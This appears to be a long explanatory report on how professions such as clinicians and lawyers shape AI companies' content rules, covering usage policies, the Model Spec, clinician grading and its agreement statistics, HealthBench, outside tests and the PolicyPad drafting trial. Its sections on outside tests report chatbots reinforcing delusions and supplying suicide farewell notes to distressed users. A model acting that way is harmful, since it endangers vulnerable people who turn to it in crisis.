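# Involving affected professions in writing AI usage policies

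## What are AI content rules, and which professions have a stake in them?

AI content rules are written rules for what an AI system may say, show and help people do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies write them for chatbots and image generators that more than a billion people use. Many of these rules affect people's work. For example, a rule on self-harm affects what a psychiatrist's patient reads, and a rule on cloned voices affects what an actor can earn. An occupation counts as an affected profession when its members use the system at work, appear in its output, serve people who use it, or compete with it.

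Companies have asked some of these professions for advice, and others have pressed for a say uninvited. The rules have several layers, and changing one can leave the others unchanged, so readers need to know how the layers fit together to judge what effect the professions have had.

### The layers

The most visible AI content rules are usage policies, which are companies' published rules on what people may use their systems for. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibits customers from using the company's services for harassment, fraud or real-money gambling, among many other uses. People who break the rules can lose access and can appeal.

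A behaviour specification describes how the model itself should respond. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its model Claude. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. "Root" rules are fixed prohibitions that no customer can lift, such as the ban on helping to build biological weapons. Only OpenAI can change "system" rules. The other three levels are defaults that developers (the businesses that build products on the model) can switch off, defaults that users can switch off, and "guidelines" that context alone can override. For example, a request to talk like a pirate is enough to override the guideline against swearing.

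Specifications are fairly general, so companies also keep taxonomies, which are detailed guides that sort conversations into types and describe good and bad responses to each. The public sees few of them. OpenAI keeps some detailed policies confidential because a precise list of dangerous information can be dangerous. The public learned of one of Meta's internal guides, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, only when Reuters reported on it in August 2025. It runs to more than 200 pages and includes examples of acceptable and unacceptable chatbot replies.

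Automated filters are separate programs that score a request, an image or a reply and then block it or pass it to a human reviewer. A more basic decision is whether to launch a feature, and for whom. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of OpenAI's announcements, the company released its life-sciences model GPT-6 Rosalind Research in October 2026 to a limited set of approved customers. For some professions, the launch decision matters more than the wording of any rule. An actor who objects to a video generator that can copy faces may gain little from a better rule on how it copies them.

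### From text to behaviour

Training is the slowest way to get a rule into a model. *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* (Feng, Cheong and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy for a language model as text on acceptable and unacceptable behaviour that developers use to fine-tune the model, instruct it directly, or both. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen material. Typically, staff turn the rule into sample prompts with notes on what a good reply contains. A person or a second model (a "grader") scores the model's replies, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

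OpenAI uses a similar method to test its models against the Model Spec. Each test prompt comes with a short rubric that gives the grader the key issue, and at least one researcher reviewed every prompt by hand. The rubric gives a general phrase its practical meaning, but a clinician who helped with the phrase may have had no part in the rubric.

System instructions take effect faster because they need no retraining. They are text that the company places before the user's first message, and the model reads them together with the conversation. A company can vary them by product or by the user's age. Developers can add their own instructions, which have less authority than the company's.

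Filters and routing operate outside the model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe how, in autumn 2025, a router moved conversations with signs of acute distress to the company's slower reasoning models. That October, OpenAI updated a faster model, GPT-5 Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, and then began sending such conversations to it.

AI models don't always behave as their written rules say they should. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons: training can lag behind the text, it can teach behaviour that contradicts the text, it can never cover every situation, and a model may generalise from it in unintended ways. OpenAI also usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models currently do. A profession that gets a sentence into the document has therefore obtained a statement of intent,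 which is worth something, but less than a change in what the chatbot tells people.

OpenAI also says that anyone at the company can propose a change to its rules, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the result. Outsiders give input through feedback forms, public criticism and organised efforts to gather public views.

### One rule through the layers: advice that needs a licence

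The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* that took effect on 29 October 2025 barred people from using the services to give "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional had "appropriate involvement". OpenAI's 2024 policy had placed a similar condition on developers, but the new text applied across all OpenAI products. ChatGPT continued to answer medical and legal questions, although some readers took the new text to mean that it would stop. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reported that Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of medical AI, said the model's behaviour had not changed.

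Lawyers who read the clause closely saw it as a way to allocate blame. The law firm Baker Donelson's note *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* advised organisations that people could still ask for legal, medical and financial advice, and that the revision was essentially an attempt to limit liability for the answers. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* interpreted the revision the same way and included Google and Anthropic among the companies that use such terms to shift the burden to users.

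Since November 2026, the reworded policy has prohibited customers from building or offering AI tools that give other people tailored advice that only licence-holders may give. It still makes an exception where a licensed professional has "appropriate involvement", a term it does not define. On a plain reading, the clause no longer covers a tenant who asks ChatGPT about their own lease, but it does cover a start-up that sells a lease-advice chatbot. A new sentence forbids customers from stating or implying that the AI holds professional credentials. The changelog lists changes on children, high-stakes uses and national security but not the rewording, so a bar association that followed only the changelog would have missed it.

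The October 2025 Model Spec, a behaviour specification, handled the same concern differently. By default, the model should inform people without giving definitive advice that is best left to a licensed professional. In one example, a user gets dizzy on standing up. The approved reply explains that a sudden drop in blood pressure is a typical cause, names others, and says when to see a doctor. A reply that gives only a diagnosis breaks the rule. In a parallel example about buying shares, a reply that offers little beyond a disclaimer also breaks it.

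This default was at developer level, so a company building software for hospitals could switch it off. The usage policy was then the remaining safeguard, but the model has no good way to apply it, because whether a doctor will review the answer depends on what happens outside the conversation. According to the Model Spec, OpenAI handles some misuse mainly outside the model because the breach is in what people do with the text afterwards.

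On 24 November 2026, four days after the reworded clause took effect, OpenAI offered developers healthcare versions of its models that can search an index of medical evidence and cite what they find. Releasebot reproduces the caution that the models do not replace professional medical judgment.

A doctor who wants ChatGPT to answer patients differently would therefore gain little from amending the usage policy, and would need to seek changes to the specification or the taxonomies and rubrics beneath it. But for a doctor worried about commercial symptom-checkers, the usage policy and its enforcement matter most.

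### Four kinds of stake

Security researchers are the clearest example of a profession with a stake as **users**. Someone hired to test a bank's defences may need working attack code, and a criminal targeting the bank would ask for the same thing. Security researchers tend to favour verified access, meaning looser rules for people who have proved their identity, profession or purpose. OpenAI's *Changelog* records one such scheme from August 2026, with two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for approved defenders working on authorised engagements.

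Actors and singers have a stake as **people depicted**, which gives them reason to want tighter rules. OpenAI prohibits using a person's likeness or voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", which seems to allow an obvious caricature. A performer may want consent to be required in every case, whereas a satirist would want the rule to stay limited to uses that could confuse people.

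A psychotherapist who never uses ChatGPT may still see its effects every week when advising patients who do. As an adviser, the therapist has a stake in how the model responds to a person in trouble. For example, a user might write that they have lost their job, cannot pay the rent and want to know where to buy rope. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, the model should recognise the risk and offer help, and giving a list of hardware shops is a violation. Yet the same therapist, preparing a training session on suicide risk, might want frank answers that they would not want a patient to receive.

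The **competitor's** views are the hardest to judge fairly. A solicitor who charges for simple wills has good reason to want a strict licensed-advice clause, since a badly drafted will can ruin a family. But the clause would also protect the solicitor's fees, and people who cannot afford a solicitor would lose out. Even if the argument about quality is sound, the person making it has money at stake. Capture, the bending of a rule-making process to a narrow interest, can begin this way without any bad faith.

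Most professions hold several of these stakes at once. A family doctor may use a model to draft letters, correct what patients have read in it, and lose some consultations to it. When a company reports that it "consulted physicians", the answers it got depend partly on which of these roles it consulted them in.

### Degrees of involvement

The standard scale for this kind of question comes from city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, drew on federal urban renewal, anti-poverty and Model Cities programmes to rank eight forms of participation by how much power citizens gained. The lowest two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials use meetings to win people over or "cure" them of their complaints. Arnstein grouped the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism because people could hear and be heard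 but had no assurance that anyone would act on what they said. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control, in which citizens share or hold the power to decide.

The forms of involvement in AI content rules map onto the ladder roughly as follows.

| Degree of involvement | What the profession can do | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Learn what the rule is | Informing |
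| Consultation | Give views; the company decides | Consultation |
| Advisory council | Give views as a standing group; the company decides | Placation |
| Co-drafting | Write or edit the text of the rule | Placation, or partnership if the company must keep the text |
| Negotiation | Withhold something the company needs until both sides agree | Partnership |
| Veto | Block a rule or a launch | Delegated power |

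Arnstein's ladder is an imperfect fit here for two reasons. Arnstein labels all consultation without a guarantee of influence as tokenism, but some consultations do change rules. The term is more useful if kept for involvement that appears to offer influence but has no real chance of changing the decision. The ladder is also based on the assumption that giving participants more power is fairer. Arnstein was writing about poor residents facing city hall, whereas doctors and lawyers have associations, licences and lobbyists. If lawyers could veto AI rules on legal answers, they could block help for people who cannot pay for a lawyer.

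Co-drafting can also give experts less control than it appears to. Feng and colleagues observed 15 weeks of twice-weekly workshops in which an AI company and nine experts from an undisclosed field worked on rules for a model. The experts drafted and edited policy statements and spent much of their time on wording, but they were never able to try a model that followed their rules. One expert said that a rule that seems good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize".

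Those workshops are a fair example of co-design, in which designers and people without design training make something together. The term describes how people work together but doesn't specify who makes the decisions. Participatory design has a more political origin. It began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, where trade unions and researchers responded to the computer systems that employers were introducing. Its premise is that people whose work a system will change should help make the decisions about it, which can include whether to have the system at all. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters for content rules because a company can co-design a taxonomy with therapists without ever asking them whether it should offer a companion chatbot.

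### The specifications in late 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company made the change because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI retired most of its detailed guidance on style but kept stronger defaults such as objectivity. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company's models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

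The Model Spec's structure has changed less than its headings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged and the chain of command fundamentally the same. Mowshowitz objects that some of what OpenAI removed as style, such as a section telling the model to love humanity, was not a matter of style. Mowshowitz also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. This second objection is more relevant to professions, because difficult cases are where a nurse or a defence lawyer has most to add.

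Newsroom America reports that "care" includes following relevant social and professional norms. This could make a profession's own standards part of how the model behaves, but someone has to decide what those norms are, and professions disagree about them internally and across countries. In its account of the Model Spec in March, OpenAI had argued that people need explicit rules to debate, because telling a model only to be "helpful and safe" would leave the boundaries to the model.

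Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI's document relies on rules of action. Mowshowitz thinks the October revision widened this difference. An outside profession can fairly easily propose an amendment to a rule, but it is harder to see what it would propose for a description of good character, except perhaps examples. Google's prohibited-use policy and short guidelines for its Gemini app give a profession much less text to work on.

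European regulation may push companies to put more of their models' intended behaviour in writing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a measure on describing a model and its behaviour. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, turns that measure into criteria for judging specifications, such as whether a document includes the significant behaviours the company intends. The brief predicts that the code will serve as a benchmark for compliance with the EU AI Act, which would give companies that have not signed the code a reason to meet the same criteria.

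## How have clinicians' judgements been turned into rules for chatbots?

OpenAI has used the judgement of mental health clinicians in two different ways. In early 2024 it brought nine experts together to sort users' messages and write rules. In 2025 it had a far larger pool of doctors and psychologists write and grade individual replies and comment on its approach. The first group had more say over the wording of rules, but the second group's work had a clearer effect on ChatGPT.

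### The 2024 workshops

*PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about the workshops Feng and colleagues observed. It identifies the AI company as OpenAI and the experts' field, previously undisclosed, as clinical mental health. OpenAI and its collaborators ran 19 online workshops of 60 to 90 minutes between January and April 2024. Eight of the nine experts had doctorates in clinical psychology and the ninth had a master's degree. All were in the United States, and OpenAI and its data partners recruited and paid them.

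In the early sessions, the experts mainly sorted sample queries of the kind a distressed user might type. They read the queries, agreed on labels, decided when to merge or split them, and assigned one to each query. This matters because a rule such as "ask about immediate danger" is of little use until someone has decided which messages it covers.

Later sessions concentrated on rules. The experts reviewed proposals in a shared spreadsheet, suggested changes, merged overlapping rules and voted on which ones the model should follow. Some sessions mixed sorting with rule-writing, and the experts often revised earlier work.

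Sample conversations were the most productive material. After reading a message that hinted at dark thoughts, one expert said the model should find out how severe the thoughts were, how long they had lasted and what support the person had. Another suggested asking users to rate how safe they felt from zero to ten, in case they could not reach a professional quickly. A third wanted the model to ask what the person could afford before suggesting a therapist.

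Some of the rules differed from what a therapist would do. One expert pointed out that playing down a patient's feelings can sometimes help, but that a model would struggle to judge when, so the group barred the model from doing it at all.

The experts had no model that followed their rules, so they could not check how a rule against minimising feelings would work. A chatbot given this rule might respond with more care, or it might treat every bad day as a crisis. The experts had internet access and could have tried their ideas on public chatbots, but Feng and colleagues never saw them do so. The researchers thought the experts may have been too busy with the exercises or may not have known how to give a chatbot standing instructions.

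The experts spent much of their time on wording, including that of the labels and ideal replies they wrote in one exercise. Several thought this a poor use of their expertise. The facilitators agreed that a language model could tidy the text later, provided the experts had supplied enough substance. This would save time, but graders and models work from the final wording, which the clinicians might never see.

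Feng and colleagues led some of the workshops they studied, and in the last three they showed the experts early versions of PolicyPad, a tool for testing a model against draft rules. The researchers describe how the group wrote its rules but do not show whether any were used in a released model. OpenAI's main account of its 2025 work with clinicians doesn't mention the workshops.

### The Global Physician Network

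By 2025 OpenAI had a more urgent reason to seek advice. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that in March of that year chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) described a Global Physician Network of more than 250 doctors who had practised in 60 countries. The company had already worked with the network for a year on tests of medical answers, and more than 90 members had contributed to research on mental health. The network is separate from OpenAI's advisory Expert Council on Well-Being and AI.

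By late October the network had nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, and more than 170 of them had worked on mental health. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), each of these clinicians did at least one of four tasks: writing ideal replies, analysing the model's replies, rating the safety of replies from different models, and giving general feedback. OpenAI did not say how many did each task, so the total could include both a psychiatrist who wrote dozens of replies and a family doctor who commented once on the general approach.

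OpenAI describes its process in five steps:

1. Staff map the kinds of harm that could occur.
2. They begin to measure those harms, using tests, data from real conversations and user research.
3. Outside mental health and safety experts review the company's definitions and policies.
4. Staff train the model further and change the product.
5. They measure again and repeat the work where needed.

OpenAI brings in outside experts only in the third step, after it has drafted its definition of the problem, whereas the experts in 2024 built the categories themselves. OpenAI says the clinicians "validated" its decision to begin with psychosis and mania, which suggests they reviewed the choice but did not make it. This is consultation on Arnstein's ladder, even though the ideal replies may have shaped the model more directly than any rule the 2024 group wrote.

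OpenAI's process relies on taxonomies for mental health, emotional reliance, and suicide and self-harm. The mental health taxonomy covers signs of psychosis and mania as well as milder signals such as an isolated delusion. The one on emotional reliance separates healthy use from attachment that crowds out a person's relationships or obligations. OpenAI published a short description and some sample replies, but not the taxonomies themselves. In one sample, a user believes that passing aircraft are inserting thoughts into their head. In the approved reply, the chatbot takes the fear seriously, says plainly that no aircraft can do this, and offers a calming exercise.

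Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues published a taxonomy in the journal JMIR Mental Health with six categories of mental health crisis, together with more than 2,000 user messages for testing chatbots. Because this taxonomy is public, other clinicians can dispute its categories, which they can't do with OpenAI's confidential one.

OpenAI also updated its Model Spec on 27 October 2025. Under that edition, the model should respect users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs linked to distress, respond safely to signs of delusion or mania, and notice indirect signs of suicide risk. *AI craziness mitigation efforts* quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI as saying that the section on real-world ties was new and at root level. A company that builds a companion chatbot on OpenAI's models therefore cannot switch it off.

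How much of this text came from clinicians is less clear. OpenAI says the additions made "longstanding goals more explicit", and it does not credit any sentence to an outside expert. The Model Spec usually describes behaviour that models have yet to learn, but in this case OpenAI released the retrained model on 3 October, more than three weeks before it published the new text.

### The October 2025 results

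OpenAI reported three kinds of results for the retrained model. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and compared the new model with older ones. The company also made its own estimate from live conversations and ran an automated test.

| Area | Clinicians' review: fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o | OpenAI's estimate from live traffic: fewer non-compliant replies than GPT-5 in August | Automated test: compliant replies, August and October |
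|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 39% (677 replies) | 65% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 replies) | 65% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 replies) | About 80% | 50% and 97% |

The clinicians' figures deserve the most weight because people with relevant training made the judgements. However, the figures are relative, so a 40% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 30% of replies or from 5% to 3%, and OpenAI did not say which. The company's headline figure of 65 to 80% is based on a comparison with the August version of GPT-5 instead of the older GPT-4o, so it does not directly corroborate the clinicians' result.

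The automated scores are the most dramatic evidence but also the weakest. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), AI graders checked the replies against the company's own policies. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August model was likely to score poorly, and some of the new model's gain may come from this choice of cases.

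Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an MIT lab, which had earlier worked with OpenAI, found that the new model did significantly better in simulated mental health crises but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

None of these measurements shows that users fared better. Suppose the taxonomy defines a good reply as one that acknowledges the person's distress, does not endorse a false belief and gives a helpline number. A grader can check all of this from a transcript, but not whether the person rang the helpline, slept that night or opened another chat an hour later. The taxonomy could also be wrong. If it gives full marks for a helpline number when a clinician would have kept the person talking, compliance could rise while the quality of help fell.

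In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a guide for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out that telling someone to call a helpline is not a safety plan. A clinician and patient write a safety plan together, listing warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to keep dangerous items out of reach. Saltz and Leibowicz also cite research in which adolescents with depression or anxiety were more likely to engage with care after a "warm handoff", a direct introduction to the next service, than after an electronic referral.

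In March 2026 the Partnership held a workshop at OpenAI's New York offices for more than 50 people, including clinicians, AI company staff and people with experience of suicidal thoughts. Participants broadly agreed that it was not enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own rubrics.

To show that users benefit, researchers would have to follow people as well as grade replies. OpenAI and MIT had done some of this before the 2025 work, analysing survey answers from more than 4,000 users and following 981 people through a month of daily use. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this doesn't show that the chatbot caused them. Safety researchers proposed reminders to take a break, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the idea lapsed until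 reports emerged of severe effects on some users.

The October work led to one lasting change in procedure. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card addendum* confirms that the mental health and emotional reliance tests became part of the safety review before each release. In February 2026, the company said in *An update on our mental health-related work* that it had also developed tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. OpenAI estimated in October that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.35 million of the 900 million weekly users it reported in February.

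### What 74% agreement means

The clinicians who graded the October replies often disagreed with one another. OpenAI reported that two experts reached the same verdict on 71 to 77% of replies and described reliability as "fair". Raw percentages like these overstate reliability, because two people guessing at random would also agree some of the time.

Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for chance agreement. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, then kappa = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

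If two clinicians agree on 74% of replies, the middle of OpenAI's range, and each marks half of the replies as undesired, they would both say "undesired" by chance 25% of the time and "acceptable" another 25%. Chance agreement, *e*, is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.74 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.48.

If each clinician instead marks only 30% of replies as undesired, chance agreement rises to 0.58 (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) and kappa falls to 0.38 (0.16 / 0.42). Out of 100 replies, they would disagree on 26 and both mark only 17 as undesired. When one marked a reply as undesired, the other would agree 57% of the time. OpenAI did not publish the share of replies that its clinicians marked as undesired, so outsiders cannot calculate the true kappa.

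*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that 40 contractors who ranked ordinary AI answers for OpenAI's 2022 work on following instructions agreed with each other 72 to 77% of the time. Raw agreement among the clinicians was no higher, though the tasks were different.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons behind such disagreements. Three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 replies from four AI models. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

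In interviews, each psychiatrist explained their scores coherently. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to cultural background. Jafari and colleagues concluded that averaging the scores produces a compromise that may match no clinician's view of good care. Three people are too few to show how common each approach is, but the study shows that training and a shared rubric do not guarantee agreement.

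Psychiatrists may find it easier to agree on how much danger a person is in than on what a chatbot should say. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists used a written rubric to sort 20 posts into four levels of suicide risk. Each pair differed on two or three posts, and never by more than one level. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that a company could have good clinical support for how it detects risk and much weaker support for its rule on how to reply.

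A company that claims clinical backing for a rule should state how many clinicians judged that particular point, whether they judged it separately, and how they split. The 2024 group settled many of its disagreements quickly in discussion, which is useful for drafting but can hide differences that separate ratings would reveal. The company can fairly cite the clinicians' support when nearly all of them agree. If they divide, for example over how firmly to steer someone towards a helpline, the company is choosing between schools of practice and should say so.

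Jafari and colleagues want developers to preserve such disagreement in training instead of averaging it away. Developers would still face a difficult choice, because a person in crisis will receive one reply.

### HealthBench and its successor

OpenAI had already recorded doctors' judgements in more detail in HealthBench, which it released in 2025. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations with physician-written criteria for judging the replies. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to build it, and that it contains 48,562 different criteria, almost ten per conversation.

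Each criterion carries positive or negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. For a message about chest pain, a doctor might award points for telling the user to call an ambulance and deduct points for advising a night's rest. Such specific criteria leave less room for interpretation than a general verdict of "undesired", and a doctor can object to one without rejecting the whole test.

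OpenAI's GPT-4.1 does the scoring. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that the model agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. This makes it a reasonable substitute for one more doctor, but if doctors often disagree, matching their rate of agreement is a modest standard.

Narrow criteria can help AI graders in mental health as well. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three AI models judged replies to users with signs of psychosis on seven criteria, such as whether a reply stigmatised the person or validated a delusion. Their agreement with the human consensus, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 overall, but was only 0.34 for one model on one criterion.

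The successor, *HealthBench Professional*, deals with disagreement more directly by having three or more physicians write and revise the criteria for each example over three phases. The test covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT at work, including advice on a patient's care, documentation and medical research, so the doctors are setting standards for a tool that their own profession uses. In the October work, clinicians were judging replies meant for the public, who had no comparable part in the process.

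### Tests by outsiders

Later tests by other organisations support part of OpenAI's account. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (August 2026) reported that Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Transluce measured 14 behaviours across dozens of models and found that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions.

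Most of the models were still too willing to help with farewell notes or fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. They often expressed concern and then supplied the material in the same reply. A grader who looked only for empathy and a helpline number would pass such a reply. OpenAI and Anthropic sent Transluce anonymised patterns from real chats, which made the simulated users more realistic.

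Long conversations and subtle signals remain difficult for chatbots. In November 2025, a month after OpenAI announced its results, the non-profit Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of support for teenagers. They found that performance fell sharply in longer conversations, according to Harrison Dupré's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*.

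Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) covered a test of six models by the company Mpathic. Fifty licensed clinicians designed the test's 300 role-plays about suicide. The models handled explicit risk fairly well but often missed indirect signs, and they did worse in a separate test on eating disorders. Leading AI companies pay Mpathic for advice, so it is less independent than Transluce or Common Sense Media.

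In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo-2-32b, an open model, against clinically informed guidelines. As users gave more signs of suicide risk, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking, whereas a clinician would continue the conversation. The researchers think other models may behave similarly, but they tested only this one.

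### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic has named the outside organisations it works with on suicide and self-harm, but has said much less about what they changed. In *Protecting well-being of users*, the company says its training data come partly from people's feedback and partly from its own thinking about Claude's ideal character. In-house experts help decide what Claude should and shouldn't do in sensitive conversations.

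Anthropic's longest-standing named partner in this area is ThroughLine, which maintains a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries. When a classifier (a small AI model that scans conversations) detects possible suicide risk, Claude.ai displays a banner with ThroughLine's local listings. Anthropic says it also built ThroughLine's advice on empathetic crisis response into the product. ThroughLine's *Suicidal ideation and self-harm detection in conversational AI* introduces the clinical psychologist who leads this work and helps companies' safety teams turn clinical research into safeguards.

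The most visible results are the banner and a help page. In *Crisis helpline support in Claude*, Anthropic credits ThroughLine with helping to answer common questions, such as whether a helpline costs money. The banner and help page are useful to someone nervous about calling, but neither sets rules for what Claude says.

The International Association for Suicide Prevention may have more influence on Claude's replies. In late 2025 Anthropic said it had begun working with the association, which was bringing together clinicians, researchers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts to guide training, product design and testing. In its published protocol on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic cites "consultation with various external partners" but does not identify any recommendation it adopted or rejected.

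Anthropic's test results have a similar gap, because the company did not say how many clinicians helped to define an "appropriate" response or how often they agreed. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of longer scenarios about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. When asked to continue real conversations that an older model had handled, sometimes badly, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Opus 4.1 36%. As with OpenAI's October figures, the company measured replies against its own standard.

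Google and Meta have disclosed even less. Saltz and Leibowicz compared the companies' public documents as of February 2026. They found that Google banned dangerous outputs, used safety filters, and directed users at high risk to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. Meta, they found, banned the use of its Llama models for self-harm or suicide and offered developers an optional filter called Llama Guard. Their comparison includes no clinician network, agreement figures or account of how professionals shaped the rules at either company. Meta took part in the March 2026 workshop, but participants could not attribute others' comments without consent.

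Google's Megan Jones Bell told Axios that the company applies a "research-backed approach" to crisis support in its AI tools, without saying which professionals it had consulted. An earlier study by the research organisation RAND shows why the choice of professionals matters. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* reports that 13 mental health clinicians rated the risk of answering 30 questions directly, and the researchers then put the questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The version of Gemini they tested did not give the number of people who die by suicide in the United States each year, although the clinicians had placed that question in the lowest risk category.

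## Do rules drafted with professionals differ from rules drafted without them?

When therapists and lawyers write rules for chatbots, they include things that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents leave out, such as what a chatbot should find out before it answers. It is harder to show that professional knowledge explains the difference. The main experiment on the subject, a trial of a drafting tool called PolicyPad, compared two tools and had professionals use both, so it did not test whether non-professionals would write different rules.

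### The PolicyPad trial

For most of OpenAI's 2024 workshops, clinicians had no model that followed the rules they wrote. Feng and colleagues built PolicyPad to fill this gap, and the clinicians tried early versions in the last three workshops. The tool is a shared document with a chatbot beside it, and the chatbot takes whatever the group has written in the document as its instructions. The group works in a cycle:

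1. Members read scenarios, which are sample conversations between a user and a chatbot.
2. They agree on a few standards for the rules, for example that each rule should make clear when it applies.
3. They draft rules together.
4. Each member tests the draft privately, either by having the chatbot answer a scenario again or by continuing the conversation.
5. The group revises the rules, adds scenarios if it needs them, and tests again.

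Members can also rewrite a poor answer as they would like it to read, and a second AI model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then suggests a rule that would lead the chatbot towards the better version.

The trial involved 22 people, ten from mental health and twelve from law, in eight groups of two to four. All had at least two years of practical experience, although nine of the twelve from law were still completing a degree. Five of the mental health experts had taken part in the 2024 workshops.

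Each group wrote two sets of rules for the chatbot, one on its conversational tone and one on "guardrails", firm limits for safety and legal compliance. The group drafted one set in PolicyPad and the other in a simpler tool, with 25 minutes for each, and the researchers varied the order and which tool was used for which task. The simpler tool had the same editor and chatbot but no built-in scenarios, standards or suggested rules. Participants using it could ask for the scenarios' opening messages in a separate document.

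| | PolicyPad | Simpler tool |
|---|---|---|
| New statements | 40 | 10 |
| New statements as a share of the total | 51.9% | 18.2% |
| Total statements (calculated from the rows above) | 77 | 55 |
| Importance of what the rules covered, out of 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Agreement with the rules, out of 5 | 4 | 4 |

The ratings in the last two rows came from experts who read rules written by another group in their field. PolicyPad helped experts write more unusual rules, but these ratings did not differ significantly between the tools. With only 22 raters, the trial could have missed a modest difference.

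A statement counted as new if it added something to a comparison set. The set contained OpenAI's April 2025 Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude, and principles from earlier workshops with lawyers, published in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged each statement under three different definitions of novelty, and a statement had to meet all three to remain. Two members of the research team then separately judged the remaining statements against relevant passages from the comparison set.

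The raters' initial kappa was 0.41, well above chance but far from full agreement. They disagreed mostly about what "novel" meant. They resolved their disagreements through discussion, except on two statements, which they counted as not new.

A low kappa is partly expected because GPT-4.1 had already removed the easy cases. Still, the figure of 40 depends heavily on how two researchers understood one word, and the paper doesn't mention hiding from them which tool had produced each statement.

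Suggestions from o4-mini, which only PolicyPad offered, may also explain some of the gap between the tools. Participants accepted every rule it suggested. One group drafted slowly until the suggestions arrived, and one participant accepted imperfect suggestions because they prompted further ideas. Feng and colleagues do not say how many of the 40 new statements began as suggestions from the model.

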